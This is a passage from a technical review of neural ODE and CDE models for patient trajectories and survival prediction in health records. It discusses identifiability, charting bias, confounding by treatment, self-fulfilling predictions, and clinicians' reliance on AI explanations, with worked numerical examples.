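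Many solvers choose their own step lengths to meet an error tolerance. Ott and colleagues saw the same change in behaviour with these solvers, depending on the tolerance. Zeng and colleagues name the software they used to solve TrajSurv's equation, but not the solver, step length or tolerance. Ott and colleagues did not test neural CDEs or health records, so it is unclear whether TrajSurv has this problem. Its developers could find out with little computation by running the trained model with a more precise solver and checking whether the predictions change noticeably.

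Passing that check would still not make the field unique. In one of the artificial tasks, a simulated particle rolls with friction until it stops in one of three valleys, and the network predicts the valley from the particle's starting position and speed. Because Ott and colleagues wrote the true equation themselves, they could compare it with the learned field. The true field has a point of attraction for each valley, but the learned field had none and instead pushed the three classes towards different regions. They conclude that the task does not determine the field, because many different models can reach high accuracy.

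Equally accurate models can have different internal dynamics, a problem machine-learning researchers call underspecification. For example, a point in a medical latent space where the motion stops might look like a stable phase of an illness, but an equally accurate model could have no such point. Nguyen and Guilloux's conflicting explanations of breast cancer survival show a similar problem.

### Correct populations, incorrect paths

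A model can also describe a whole population perfectly while getting individual patients wrong. *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple example. It also introduces EHRFlow, which forecasts a patient's future records by moving a latent state along a learned vector field.

In the example, a patient's state at time t is a + bt, where a is the present state and b is the patient's own rate of change. Both vary between patients with mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent. The best field that uses only the current state and the time takes each patient to

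a√(1 + t²)

This model gives exactly the right distribution of patients at every future time, with variance 1 + t². But in the model every patient moves further from the average, when half of those above the average are actually falling. A patient with a = 1 and b = −1 reaches 0 at time 1, while the model predicts 1.41.

The patient's history reduces the error because it contains information about b. At time 1, the mean squared error is 1.17 without the history, 0.55 if the history accounts for half of the variation in b, and zero if it accounts for all of the variation. EHRFlow therefore feeds a summary of the patient's past into its vector field.

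The theorem does not apply directly to TrajSurv, where each patient's own measurements drive the path, but it shows the limits of some of the evidence for TrajSurv. Survival curves, calibration plots and average SOFA curves describe groups, and they can look right when individual paths are wrong.

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tested whether EHRFlow recovers the true state in five simulated diseases with 20,000 patients each. They fitted a linear formula to predict the simulator's disease severity from latent states, then applied it to the forecasts. Adding the history lowered the error in all five diseases. In kidney disease, the mean squared error fell from 0.99 to 0.78 in one version of the model and from 1.01 to 0.73 in another.

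These results are encouraging, but the linear formula would work equally well after any linear change of axes. The results therefore show that the latent state contains information about severity, but not that any particular axis represents it. The test also requires the true severity, which is known only in simulated data. The researchers could check the forecasts against the records of more than a million real patients, but they could not check the latent states. They caution that a continuous latent model may not recover the biology, because health records also reflect coding habits and when patients seek care.

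EHRFlow's paths also depend slightly on how long a forecast the user asks for. In the simulated data sets, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues compared a direct forecast for day 90 with the day-90 point of a one-year forecast. On average, the two shared about 93% of their five most likely clinical codes, so a screen that drew the patient's path would show a slightly different day 90 depending on the forecast's length.

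### Latent numbers with units

Researchers can reduce this freedom by building meaning into a model before they train it. Laurie and Lu (2023), in *Explainable deep learning for tumor dynamic modeling and overall survival prediction*, did this with TDNODE, a neural ODE for tumour size. They used 1,105 patients from a lung cancer trial and kept 216 of them for testing. The model receives the sum of the tumours' longest diameters at each scan. One encoder turns the sizes before treatment into a starting state of four numbers. Another turns the later sizes, up to week 32, into two numbers, p, which stay constant for each patient. All patients share the same vector field:

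dz/dt = f(z, p)

Laurie and Lu want the two numbers in p to be kinetic rates, measured per week or per day. They therefore propose that the field should satisfy

f(z, p) × T = f(z, p × T) for every positive T

Under this condition, doubling p makes the tumour follow the same course twice as fast. For example, dz/dt = pz satisfies the condition, but dz/dt = p²z does not, because doubling p would quadruple the speed.

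The condition makes p more meaningful than TrajSurv's latent numbers. Stretching the axes of z has no effect on p, and replacing p with p³ would break the condition. But the condition still allows mixtures of the two numbers. If p₁ and p₂ are rates, then so are p₁ + p₂ and p₁ − p₂, and the field can adjust to either pair. The condition therefore fixes the units but does not make one number the growth rate and the other the shrinkage rate.

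Laurie and Lu deal with this by studying the combination of the two numbers that varies most between patients. Increasing it made the predicted tumours smaller in every patient, and higher values were associated with longer predicted survival. This is good evidence that the combination is clinically meaningful, because it rests on changes in predicted tumour size rather than on the name given to a latent number.

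It is less clear that the trained field satisfies the condition, because the network's design doesn't force it to. Laurie and Lu encourage it by cutting the training records off at different points and rescaling each piece to run from 0 to 1, which added 4,671 partial records. They report no direct test of whether the trained field satisfies the condition. A simple test would be to set both rates to zero, since the condition then requires the tumour to stop changing. Alternatively, a network of the form |p| · k(z, p/|p|), where k is any neural network, would satisfy the condition exactly by design.

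Laurie and Lu then used p to predict survival with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. On the test patients, the C-index was 0.82 with p and 0.68 with standard tumour metrics (growth rate, shrinkage rate and time to regrowth). Adding eleven features recorded at the start of the trial raised the scores to 0.84 and 0.75.

### Follow-up time in the survival prediction

The published formula for p does not have the units of a rate. Before encoding a record, TDNODE divides each measurement time by T, the time of the patient's last scan within the 32 weeks. It also standardises the tumour sizes, so the encoder's output, h, has no units. In this rescaled time, the field needs p × T, so h should equal p × T and the rate should be h/T. The paper instead multiplies:

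p = h × T

In an invented example, two patients' tumours halve by their last scan, following the same curve at different speeds. The encoder receives the same rescaled record for both and gives the same output, here 0.69.

| Patient | Last scan (T) | Encoder output (h) | h / T | h × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast shrinkage | Week 10 | 0.69 | 0.069 per week | 6.9 weeks |
| Slow shrinkage | Week 30 | 0.69 | 0.023 per week | 20.7 weeks |

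Division gives the correct rates, but multiplication gives the slower tumour the larger number, in weeks instead of per week. Reading h as the rate itself, and the formula as the product that the solver needs, does not work either, because h is the same for both patients although one tumour shrinks three times as fast. Laurie and Lu's formula may be a misprint, and the released code should show whether the program multiplies or divides.

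The formula also raises a question about the survival result, because T depends partly on how long the patient lived. Someone who dies in week 15 cannot have a scan in week 30. Doctors in cancer trials may also stop scanning when the disease gets worse. If p includes T as a factor, the survival model may be able to infer from p how long each patient stayed under observation.

This effect could be large. If four patients died in weeks 15, 25, 60 and 100 and had their last scans in weeks 12, 24, 30 and 30, ranking them by the time of the last scan would give a C-index of 0.92 (counting the tie as half) without using any information about their tumours. The effect in the real trial would be smaller if most patients had scans until about week 32. Dividing by T would not remove the problem, because p would still depend on T.

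The improvement from 0.68 to 0.82 may therefore come partly from follow-up time, but the published results do not show how much. Patients with higher values of the main combination lived longer, which fits either explanation because they may have had faster shrinkage, longer follow-up or both. No published reply seems to address the question. Researchers with the trial data could answer it by predicting survival from T alone. They could also include only patients still alive at week 32 and measure survival from then, which is the fairer test if doctors would use the model at that point.

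### Physical models and written equations

DeepFHT takes its meaning from a physical picture. In this model, presented by Cristofoletto, Rollo and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Diffusion Processes for Physically Interpretable Survival Prediction*, a hidden quantity starts at a distance x₀ from a barrier and wanders randomly. The event happens when it first reaches the barrier. A neural network sets the details for each patient from features recorded at the start, so unlike TrajSurv, the model does not use later measurements. In the simplest version, survival is

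S(t) = erf(x₀ / √(4Dt))

Here D measures how strongly the quantity wanders, and erf is a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. Because x₀ and D enter the formula only through the ratio x₀/√D, survival data cannot distinguish a frail but stable patient (small x₀, small D) from a robust but unstable one (large x₀, large D). For example, a patient with x₀ = 2 and D = 1 has the same survival curve as one with x₀ = 4 and D = 4, and both have an 84% chance of surviving to time 1.

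When Cristofoletto and colleagues plotted x₀ against D, patients tended to lie along a line. They attribute this to the limited complexity of public data sets, because the pattern disappeared in a simulated one. That may explain the plots, but even a much richer data set could not make x₀ and D separately identifiable in this version of the model.

The other version avoids the problem by setting D to 1 and adding a steady drift towards the barrier. Starting distance and drift affect the survival curve differently, so enough data from similar patients can separate them. In breast cancer records, patients with high-grade tumours started closer to the barrier and drifted towards it faster, which makes clinical sense. This version also predicted better than a Cox model on data from 9,105 seriously ill hospital patients. But starting distance and drift are identifiable only if the physical picture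 is right, and no one can measure a patient's distance from the barrier to check.

A more direct solution is to write the equation in quantities that doctors can measure. Aslanimoghanloo, ElGazzar and van Gerven (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Clinical Time Series via Latent Stochastic Differential Equations*, describe a method by Kacprzyk and colleagues for closed-form equation discovery, which learns short, readable differential equations for how patients respond to treatment. The paper also describes hybrids in which experts write part of the system and a neural network learns the rest.

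Their own simulation of lung cancer shows what such an equation can look like. Without its radiotherapy and noise terms, the volume x of a tumour under chemotherapy follows

dx/dt = (ρ log(K/x) − βc) x

Here K is the size at which an untreated tumour stops growing, ρ sets the speed of growth, c is the drug concentration, and β is the strength of the drug's effect. Since x is a volume that doctors can estimate from a scan, nobody can rescale it without changing the units. The parameters now have names that a cancer doctor would recognise.

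Even when an equation is readable, different parameter values can fit the data equally well. Suppose ρ is 0.08 and every patient has a constant drug concentration of 1. A maximum size of 100 with a drug effect of 0.10 then gives almost exactly the same growth as a maximum size of 200 with a drug effect of 0.155. The data cannot distinguish a weaker drug from a stronger one acting on a tumour with more room to grow. A study that varied the dose would separate these explanations, but a better network would not.

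Closed-form equations suit tumours better than intensive care, because one variable, size, describes much of a tumour's course. TrajSurv uses 53 features, and medicine has no accepted equation that links them all to death. For a model like that, a more realistic goal is to estimate how much each group of related measurements contributes to risk, and to check those estimates across models built in different ways.

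## Whether the explanation holds for the patient

An explanation can be wrong about the patient even if it describes the model exactly and holds for every equally accurate model. Suppose the screen shows rising urea as the reason for a high predicted risk. The rise may reflect failing kidneys, or it may partly reflect when staff chose to draw blood. Even if the kidneys are failing, lowering the urea may not improve the patient's chances of survival.

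### Fewer than two readings per feature

In the MIMIC-III data that Zeng and colleagues kept, the average patient had 4.02 usable hours out of the first 36, and 57.7% of the values in those hours were missing. That leaves an average of about 1.7 readings per feature for each patient (4.02 × 42.3%). The same calculation for eICU gives 1.4. Common measurements such as heart rate must have more readings than this, and rarer ones fewer.

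Calculating a rate of change takes at least two readings. Many features in many patients have fewer, so TrajSurv has no observed change for them, and the rule for filling gaps determines the shape of the curve. With a single reading, the natural rule is a flat line, and the feature then contributes nothing to the motion of the latent state. A clinician who reads that bilirubin did not contribute would want to know whether it was stable or was measured only once.

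Keeping only the hours with more than 20 recorded features also affects which moments the model receives. In such an hour, staff have usually sent off a large panel of blood tests. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains that hospitals routinely collect blood early in the morning so that the results are ready for the ward round. Patients with worrying symptoms may have tests at other times, so the four hours are probably a mixture of routine mornings and emergencies.

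Requiring a full record can also bias a whole study towards sicker patients. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Those with life-threatening disease had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many. The bias is probably smaller in intensive care, where all patients are ill and staff test them often.

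### The slope between blood tests

Suppose a laboratory measures a patient's creatinine four times: 1.0 mg/dL at admission, 1.6 at hour 6, 1.4 at hour 18 and 2.0 at hour 30. The table shows how fast creatinine is changing, in mg/dL per hour, at three times when nobody took blood.

| Time | Straight lines between readings | TrajSurv's smooth curve | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 8 | −0.017 | +0.032 | 0 |
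| Hour 12 | −0.017 | −0.046 | 0 |
| Hour 24 | +0.050 | +0.067 | 0 |

At hour 8, creatinine is falling, rising or constant, depending on the curve. The smooth curve overshoots, as it did with urea. It peaks at about 1.75 around hour 9 and then has to fall faster to reach 1.4 by hour 18.

All three curves give the same total change between any two readings, which is what doctors normally use. The rise from 1.0 to 1.6 meets the usual criterion for acute kidney injury on every curve. An explanation based on changes between readings would therefore be more robust than one based on the rate of change at a given moment.

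With steps, known as rectilinear interpolation, velocity no longer measures how fast creatinine changes. The curve first moves forward in time with creatinine held constant, then changes creatinine with time held constant. A rise of 0.6 is the same jump whether it took one hour or twelve, and the difference appears only in the time channel. Yet steps lowered TrajSurv's C-index only from 0.803 to 0.789, slightly more than the standard deviation of 0.011 across five runs of the smooth version. Leaving out the first 18 hours of data lowered it about as much, to 0.788.

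These experiments show that good ranking is not evidence that the speeds are right. Changes may still be important, because the step version still uses the size of each change.

Frequent testing also makes slopes steeper. If laboratory error shifts creatinine by 0.1 mg/dL between two samples, the slope is 0.1 mg/dL per hour when the samples are an hour apart and 0.008 when they are twelve hours apart. Doctors retest sicker patients sooner, so those patients' records contain steeper slopes even when their true values haven't changed. This hardly affects the latent state, because a feature's effect in a neural CDE depends mainly on how much the feature changes rather than how fast. But a screen that showed contributions per hour would exaggerate these errors.

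### What the timing of tests reveals

Doctors often order a test because they suspect a problem. Agniel, Kohane and Weber reported in 2018 that whether staff order a test, and how soon they repeat it, can help predict the patient's outcome along with the test result. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the time of day when staff order a test sometimes predicts death better than the result does.

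That review also describes a daily rhythm in the blood glucose records of critically ill patients, which researchers at first attributed to the body clock. Later work found that at least part of the rhythm arose because sicker patients had more tests. Suppose two very ill patients have a constant glucose of 200 mg/dL and eight stable patients have a constant 120. If staff test all ten in the morning but only the two very ill patients at night, the average is 136 in the morning and 200 at night, although no patient's glucose changes.

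TrajSurv's average vector field may have a similar bias. If Zeng and colleagues sampled latent states at the recorded hours, patients with more tests contributed more samples to the feature ranking.

The model's inputs do not include counts of measurements, although adding such counts greatly improved the sepsis predictions of Kidger and colleagues. The model can still learn from when tests were done, because time is one of its channels and its calculation stops at the last retained hour. Suppose the time channel adds 0.01 to the log-risk per hour. It then adds 0.34 for a patient whose last large panel was at hour 34, and 0.10 for one whose last was at hour 10. A breakdown of the risk would show this difference as an effect of passing time, when it comes from the timing of blood tests.

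A simple control would be to replace every result with the average, keep the timing, retrain the model and see how well it ranks patients. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports control analyses of how much the pattern of testing contributes to its model's predictions. It also warns that patients who live longer contribute more records, a problem related to the question about follow-up time in TDNODE.

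### Testing for illness behind the charting

*A Health Trajectory Model with Language-Informed Data Assimilation* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a latent trajectory reflects illness or charting. Its model, HealthArc, uses a neural ODE to update the latent state between records and corrects that state when a new record arrives. A language model converts each record's text, value and units into numbers, so HealthArc can use a single new result without filling in the missing ones.

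Zhou and colleagues sorted 10,267 MIMIC-IV patients into two groups by their latent trajectories. In the week after the forecast began, 204 of 3,037 patients in one group died in hospital (6.7%), compared with 36 of 7,227 in the other (0.5%). Adjusted for age and sex, the hazard was 9.56 times as high in the first group. Also adjusting for how much staff had recorded, and how often, reduced the ratio to 4.11 (95% confidence interval 2.32 to 7.30).

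Adjusting for charting removed more than a third of the association on the logarithmic scale that such models use. The comparison is inexact because the second analysis included only patients with complete charting data. The adjustment may also overcorrect, since severe illness leads to more charting. Still, the result suggests that charting accounts for a good part of the difference between the groups and that a large difference remains.

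Zhou and colleagues also checked whether patients who are close in the latent space have similar organ function. For each patient, they took a pool of others with a similar amount of charting and picked from it the five nearest in the latent space and the five most similar in charting. The six SOFA organ scores differed from the patient's by a total of 6.16 points on average for the latent-space neighbours and 7.15 for the charting neighbours.

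The 13.8% improvement is real but modest. The comparison group was weak because everyone in the pool already had similar amounts of charting, so choosing among them by charting may be little better than choosing at random. The gains were largest for the kidneys, liver and clotting. For the nervous system, the confidence interval included zero. This is a further reason for caution about TrajSurv's first case study, which relied on the patient's neighbours in the latent space to describe improving neurological symptoms.

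Charting frequency also varies greatly between databases. For the same 61 variables, Zhou and colleagues counted an average of 13.2 separate recording times in the first 36 hours in MIMIC-IV and 317.1 in eICU. Some of this gap comes from differences between the patients, since MIMIC-IV includes ordinary wards and eICU covers only critical care. But a hospital adopting a trajectory model still needs to know whether its records resemble those used for training.

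### A flow field from single scans

A latent flow can look convincing even if the data contain no change over time. In *AI-Guided Inference of Morphodynamic Attractor-like States in Glioblastoma*, Volovăț, Panaite and colleagues (2026) studied glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using one scan from each of 494 patients, taken before surgery. They used a neural network to compress each scan into 128 numbers and linked each patient to the eight with the most similar scans. They then trained a neural ODE to reproduce the steps from one patient to another, as if one tumour were turning into the next.

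When they followed this field from each patient's scan, about 87% of the paths settled in a stable region, and the endpoints formed three clusters. The method could produce these results from any uneven collection of scans, so the clusters need not be states towards which tumours evolve. Training on squared error makes the field point along the average step to a patient's neighbours. If a patient lies at 0 on a line and the nearest others lie at 2, 3 and 4, the average step is +3, towards them. The flow therefore tends to lead from unusual scans to common ones, regardless of how real tumours change.

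Volovăț and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call the flows hypotheses about possible changes. They also found that the three end states did not significantly predict survival. Adding them to a model with age and extent of surgery left the C-index at about 0.63.

Volovăț and colleagues also added small pushes to the equation to steer tumours towards the region with the best survival. In 56.8% of the simulations, the path ended close to the target. But the pushes were directions in the latent space that did not correspond to any drug or dose, so the result cannot guide treatment. TrajSurv uses better data, which track each patient over several hours, but its equation does not include treatment either.

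### Urea under dialysis

The MIMIC-III version of TrajSurv has no inputs for drugs, infusions, dialysis or ventilator settings. The eICU version has one input that staff can control directly, the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes.

Suppose urea falls from 80 to 40 mg/dL within a day in two patients. One patient's kidneys are recovering, while the other is on dialysis, which removes urea from the blood without repairing the kidneys. If all their other readings match, TrajSurv gives both the same latent trajectory and risk.

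Suppose the training data contained 100 such patients. Of the 80 who were recovering, 4 died, and of the 20 on dialysis, 8 died. The best single prediction for all of them is a 12% risk of death. That is calibrated for the whole group, but the true risk was 5% for those recovering and 40% for those on dialysis. A breakdown of the prediction might show that falling urea had lowered the risk. This would be faithful to the model and reasonable for most of the patients, but badly misleading for those on dialysis. In practice, other readings may help the model tell the two groups apart. The screen could also mark any measurement that a current treatment changes directly.

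Bicarbonate poses a similar problem. It falls when acid builds up in the blood, so a model may learn that rising bicarbonate signals recovery. A bicarbonate infusion also raises the level, but it does not cure the infection or kidney failure that produced the acid. If the predicted risk then falls, the model may only be responding to the higher level, and the patient's real risk may not have changed.

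Zeng and colleagues cite a study of bicarbonate supplements that agrees with TrajSurv, but this agreement does not show that the model has learned what bicarbonate treatment does. The study examined the effects of a treatment, whereas TrajSurv learned from measurements alone.

In the 1990s, researchers trained a model on records of patients with pneumonia, and it learned to predict a lower risk of death for those who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A doctor who sent them home because of the prediction would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

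### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Clinicians who act on a prediction can make it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital gives radiotherapy only to the patients a model expects to live longest. Fast-growing tumours shorten survival, so patients who have them don't get the treatment, even though these tumours respond best to it.

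With invented numbers, and half of the patients in each row, six-month survival might look like this:

| Tumour | With radiotherapy | Without radiotherapy | Before the model (all treated) | After the model (only slow-growing treated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Overall survival falls from 50% to 40%, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

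A calibration check would show that something had changed, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients of whom only 20% now survive. But poor calibration can also result from using the model successfully. If a ward gives extra care to patients with a predicted 40% risk of death and only 20% die, the prediction looks wrong because the extra care worked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the setting they study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed outcomes, and so was useless for those decisions.

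Their proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. In simulations of that case, they found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, even without assuming extreme treatment effects. They also show that good performance on past data, even from other hospitals, does not guarantee that acting on the model will help.

Intensive care has a version of this problem, because some patients die after doctors and families decide to stop treatment. A screen showing that a patient is following the same course as patients who died could encourage that decision, and the death would then seem to confirm the explanation. Some deaths in the training data probably also followed such decisions, so the model may partly have learned doctors' earlier judgements about who would survive.

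### What a causal reading needs

To estimate what would happen under a different treatment, researchers need a record of the treatments patients received. The record must also include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, a condition called no unmeasured confounding. Feng and colleagues note that this condition fails when clinicians act on things they never write down, such as an impression of frailty or a family's wishes. Finally, similar patients must have received different treatments, a condition called overlap.

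Suppose 200 patients have kidney failure and half of them receive dialysis. Doctors mostly choose the severe cases.

| Severity | Dialysis | No dialysis |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 of 20 died (5%) | 8 of 80 died (10%) |
| Severe | 32 of 80 died (40%) | 12 of 20 died (60%) |
| All patients | 33 of 100 died (33%) | 20 of 100 died (20%) |

Mortality is lower with dialysis in both rows but higher in the total. One way to correct for this is to weight each patient by one divided by the probability of the treatment they received. Each mild patient on dialysis had a 20% chance of receiving it, so they count five times, and each severe patient on dialysis counts 1.25 times. Mortality is then 22.5% with dialysis and 35% without. This works only because the records include severity and because 20 severe patients went without dialysis. If a protocol had sent every severe patient to dialysis, nobody could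 estimate the 60% mortality among severe patients without it.

Treatment effects are harder to estimate when one decision follows another. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a patient receives fluids, the blood pressure improves, and the new pressure influences whether the doctor starts a vasopressor. Ordinary adjustment for blood pressure would remove some of the fluids' benefit from the estimate, but ignoring blood pressure would leave the estimated effect of the vasopressor confounded.

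Weighting can handle this in principle, but the weights from each decision are multiplied together. If a patient's actual treatment had a 90% probability at each of 36 hourly decisions, the full sequence had a probability of 2.3%, so the patient counts as about 44 patients. A few unusual patients can then dominate the estimate.

### Treatments in the differential equation

Several models include treatments in a differential equation. In 2022, Seedat and colleagues introduced TE-CDE, a neural CDE that forecasts outcomes under different treatments. It uses balancing, which trains the latent state to predict the outcome while making it hard to tell from the state which treatment the patient received. This is meant to make treated and untreated patients comparable.

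When severity affects both treatment and outcome, balancing can remove information needed to predict the outcome. In the dialysis table, anyone who knows a patient's severity can guess the treatment correctly 80% of the time. A latent state that gave no information about treatment would also have to omit severity, so it could not distinguish patients with a 10% risk of death without dialysis from those with a 60% risk. *Observable Neural ODEs for Identifiable Causal Forecasting in Continuous Time* notes that balancing may not fully remove confounding that changes over time, and Feng and colleagues cite evidence that it does not always help.

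The observable neural ODE, or ObsNODE, takes a different approach. It restricts the equation so that the latent state can be worked out from the measurements and treatments. In a version with two blocks of latent numbers and a treatment a,

dz₁/dt = z₂ + φ₁(z₁, a)

dz₂/dt = φ₂(z₁, z₂, a)

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are neural networks, and z₁ is the measurements themselves. Someone who knows the treatment and the curve of the measurements can calculate the hidden part as z₂ = dz₁/dt − φ₁(z₁, a). Some of the latent numbers also have real units, unlike TrajSurv's. However, z₂ depends on the slope of the measurements, which four blood tests do not determine well. According to the paper, reconstruction from limited, noisy data is only approximate.

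With this structure, the model can handle some hidden confounding. For example, a brief spell of pain may raise a patient's blood pressure and prompt a drug at the same moment. ObsNODE's formula allows for this if such disturbances are independent over time. A lasting influence that the latent state does not capture, such as unrecorded frailty, requires a more general formula that the model does not implement.

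Simulations allow a real test because their creators know the effect of every treatment. In simulated cancer patients, ObsNODE's average error in the estimated effect on tumour volume was 0.17, compared with 0.53 for a neural ODE without the special structure. But ObsNODE's error was still far larger than the true effects of the five treatment plans, which were between −0.011 and 0.011 relative to a baseline plan. ObsNODE estimated these effects to be between 0.16 and 0.18.

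The model did better on simulated outcomes for sepsis patients, where it got the direction of every effect right. But its estimates for the five plans ranged only from −3.78 to −3.94, while the true effects ranged from −3.95 to −5.76. A doctor could have learned from the model that all five plans lowered the outcome relative to the baseline, but not which plan lowered it most.

ObsNODE was also tested on real sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV and Amsterdam, where it forecast SOFA scores and laboratory results under three antibiotics. The forecasts can be checked only for the treatment each patient received. According to the paper, causal accuracy cannot be checked on clinical data, because the outcome under the other treatment never happened.

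HealthArc also separates treatments from measurements. A recorded treatment changes a control vector, which influences how the latent state moves. The model could therefore learn that falling urea means something different during dialysis, which TrajSurv cannot do directly. But Zhou and colleagues designed HealthArc for forecasting and describe no adjustment for confounding. Starting dialysis suggests that doctors think the kidneys are failing badly, so removing it from the record might lower the predicted risk for the wrong reason.

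Another limitation of HealthArc's formula is that each new treatment record replaces the control vector instead of adding to it. If a nurse records an antibiotic while dialysis is running, dialysis drops out of the vector unless the new record also mentions it, although the latent state may retain some trace of the dialysis.

*Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (October 2026) comes closest to letting a user try out treatments. Its model divides a hospital stay into six-hour windows and forecasts the next latent state from the current state, the latest change in that state and five classes of medication. The user can change the medications and run the forecast again.

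The study tested these forecasts by matching treated patients with similar untreated ones. When it added the treatment to the untreated patients' records, their forecasts moved towards the treated group for all five classes in both databases, closing 13% to 44% of the gap. The simulated changes in laboratory results and vital signs also matched the right treatment better than the others, with an average correlation of 0.40 compared with 0.25.

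This shows that the model has learned how treated patients differ from untreated ones, but not that the treatment caused the difference. Doctors may have chosen the treated patients for reasons missing from the records, and matching cannot correct for those. The paper therefore warns against reading the forecasts as causal effects or treatment recommendations. That warning applies even more strongly to TrajSurv, which has no treatments to change.

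The world model's equation gives a further reason for caution:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + F(zₜ, aₜ)(zₜ − zₜ₋₁)

The medication aₜ acts only by multiplying the latest change in the patient's latent state. If that state has been steady, so that zₜ equals zₜ₋₁, the model predicts the same next state whatever the doctor gives. For a patient with low but stable blood pressure, it could therefore predict that a vasopressor would do nothing.

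## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Only experiments with clinicians can show how an explanation affects their decisions, because one that is true of both the model and the patient may change nothing, while a wrong one may still persuade. Researchers have run dozens of these experiments, mostly on diagnosis from images, with mixed results.

### Appropriate reliance

Researchers use "appropriate reliance" to mean that clinicians follow a model when it is right and override it when it is wrong. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) distinguish reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. They define over-reliance as relying on the model when it is less accurate than the clinician for a given decision, and under-reliance as ignoring it when it is more accurate.

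Appropriate reliance also differs from acceptance, which is how often clinicians take the advice. Suppose a model gives the right advice for 80 of 100 patients.

| Clinician | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Acceptance | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Chooses | 72 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 77% | 87% |

A study that measured only how often clinicians accept advice would favour those who follow all of it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) included only cases in which the advice was correct, so it could not detect over-reliance. Doctors can rely on AI too little or too much. In a trial on Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, they disregarded correct AI guidance in 16% of cases and changed 9% of their initially correct assessments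 to wrong ones, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*.

Reliance on a mortality model like TrajSurv is harder to judge, since one patient's survival doesn't show that a predicted 30% risk of death was wrong. Researchers would have to collect clinicians' own risk estimates for many patients, with and without the model, and compare them with how many patients died.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

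Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen of them measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

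Because this is a count of studies rather than a pooled estimate, it gives a small effect the same weight as a large one. It also provides little evidence about intensive care, since 29 of the 45 studies used images or video, 36 concerned diagnosis, and only two took place in real clinical settings. In two studies, explanations of individual decisions worked better than general descriptions of the model. For TrajSurv, this is a modest reason to expect more from risk contributions calculated for each patient than from column norms averaged over all patients.

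The largest recent experiment gives the most favourable result. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and asked each radiologist to diagnose 20 cases. One group worked alone. Each of the other three saw a different form of advice from GPT-4, an older language model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation.

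Part of that gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues also compared the groups on the cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format. The groups' accuracy on these cases was 94.0% with the step-by-step argument and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, but the argument had no significant effect. A regression on all cases that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured the step-by-step format.

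Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's errors. Their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 only partly support this.

| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Plain diagnosis | Step-by-step argument | List of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
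| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | No cases | 63.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 30.4% | 80.0% |

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument resisted wrong diagnoses far better than those who saw the list, but no better than those who saw the plain diagnosis. The list seems to have made errors harder to catch. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that listing five options discourages doctors from considering others.

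He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested explanations of a treatment recommendation. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients, first alone, then with a model's suggested dose, and then with an explanation as well. A panel of specialists set the reference doses.

| Help given | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
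|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Suggested dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Suggested dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The extra improvement from the explanation was not statistically significant. Confidence rose at each step, including among senior clinicians, whose accuracy hardly changed. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is a poor result for a safety tool, because clinicians who feel confident have less reason to check.

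He and colleagues also ran a test on ten cases in which they kept the model's suggested doses but, without telling the clinicians, shuffled the explanations so that they made no medical sense. The explanations then helped less and in some cases did harm, especially for junior doctors, so the clinicians had paid attention to their content. The size of the harm is very uncertain because there were only ten cases and the measure of benefit mixes accuracy with confidence.

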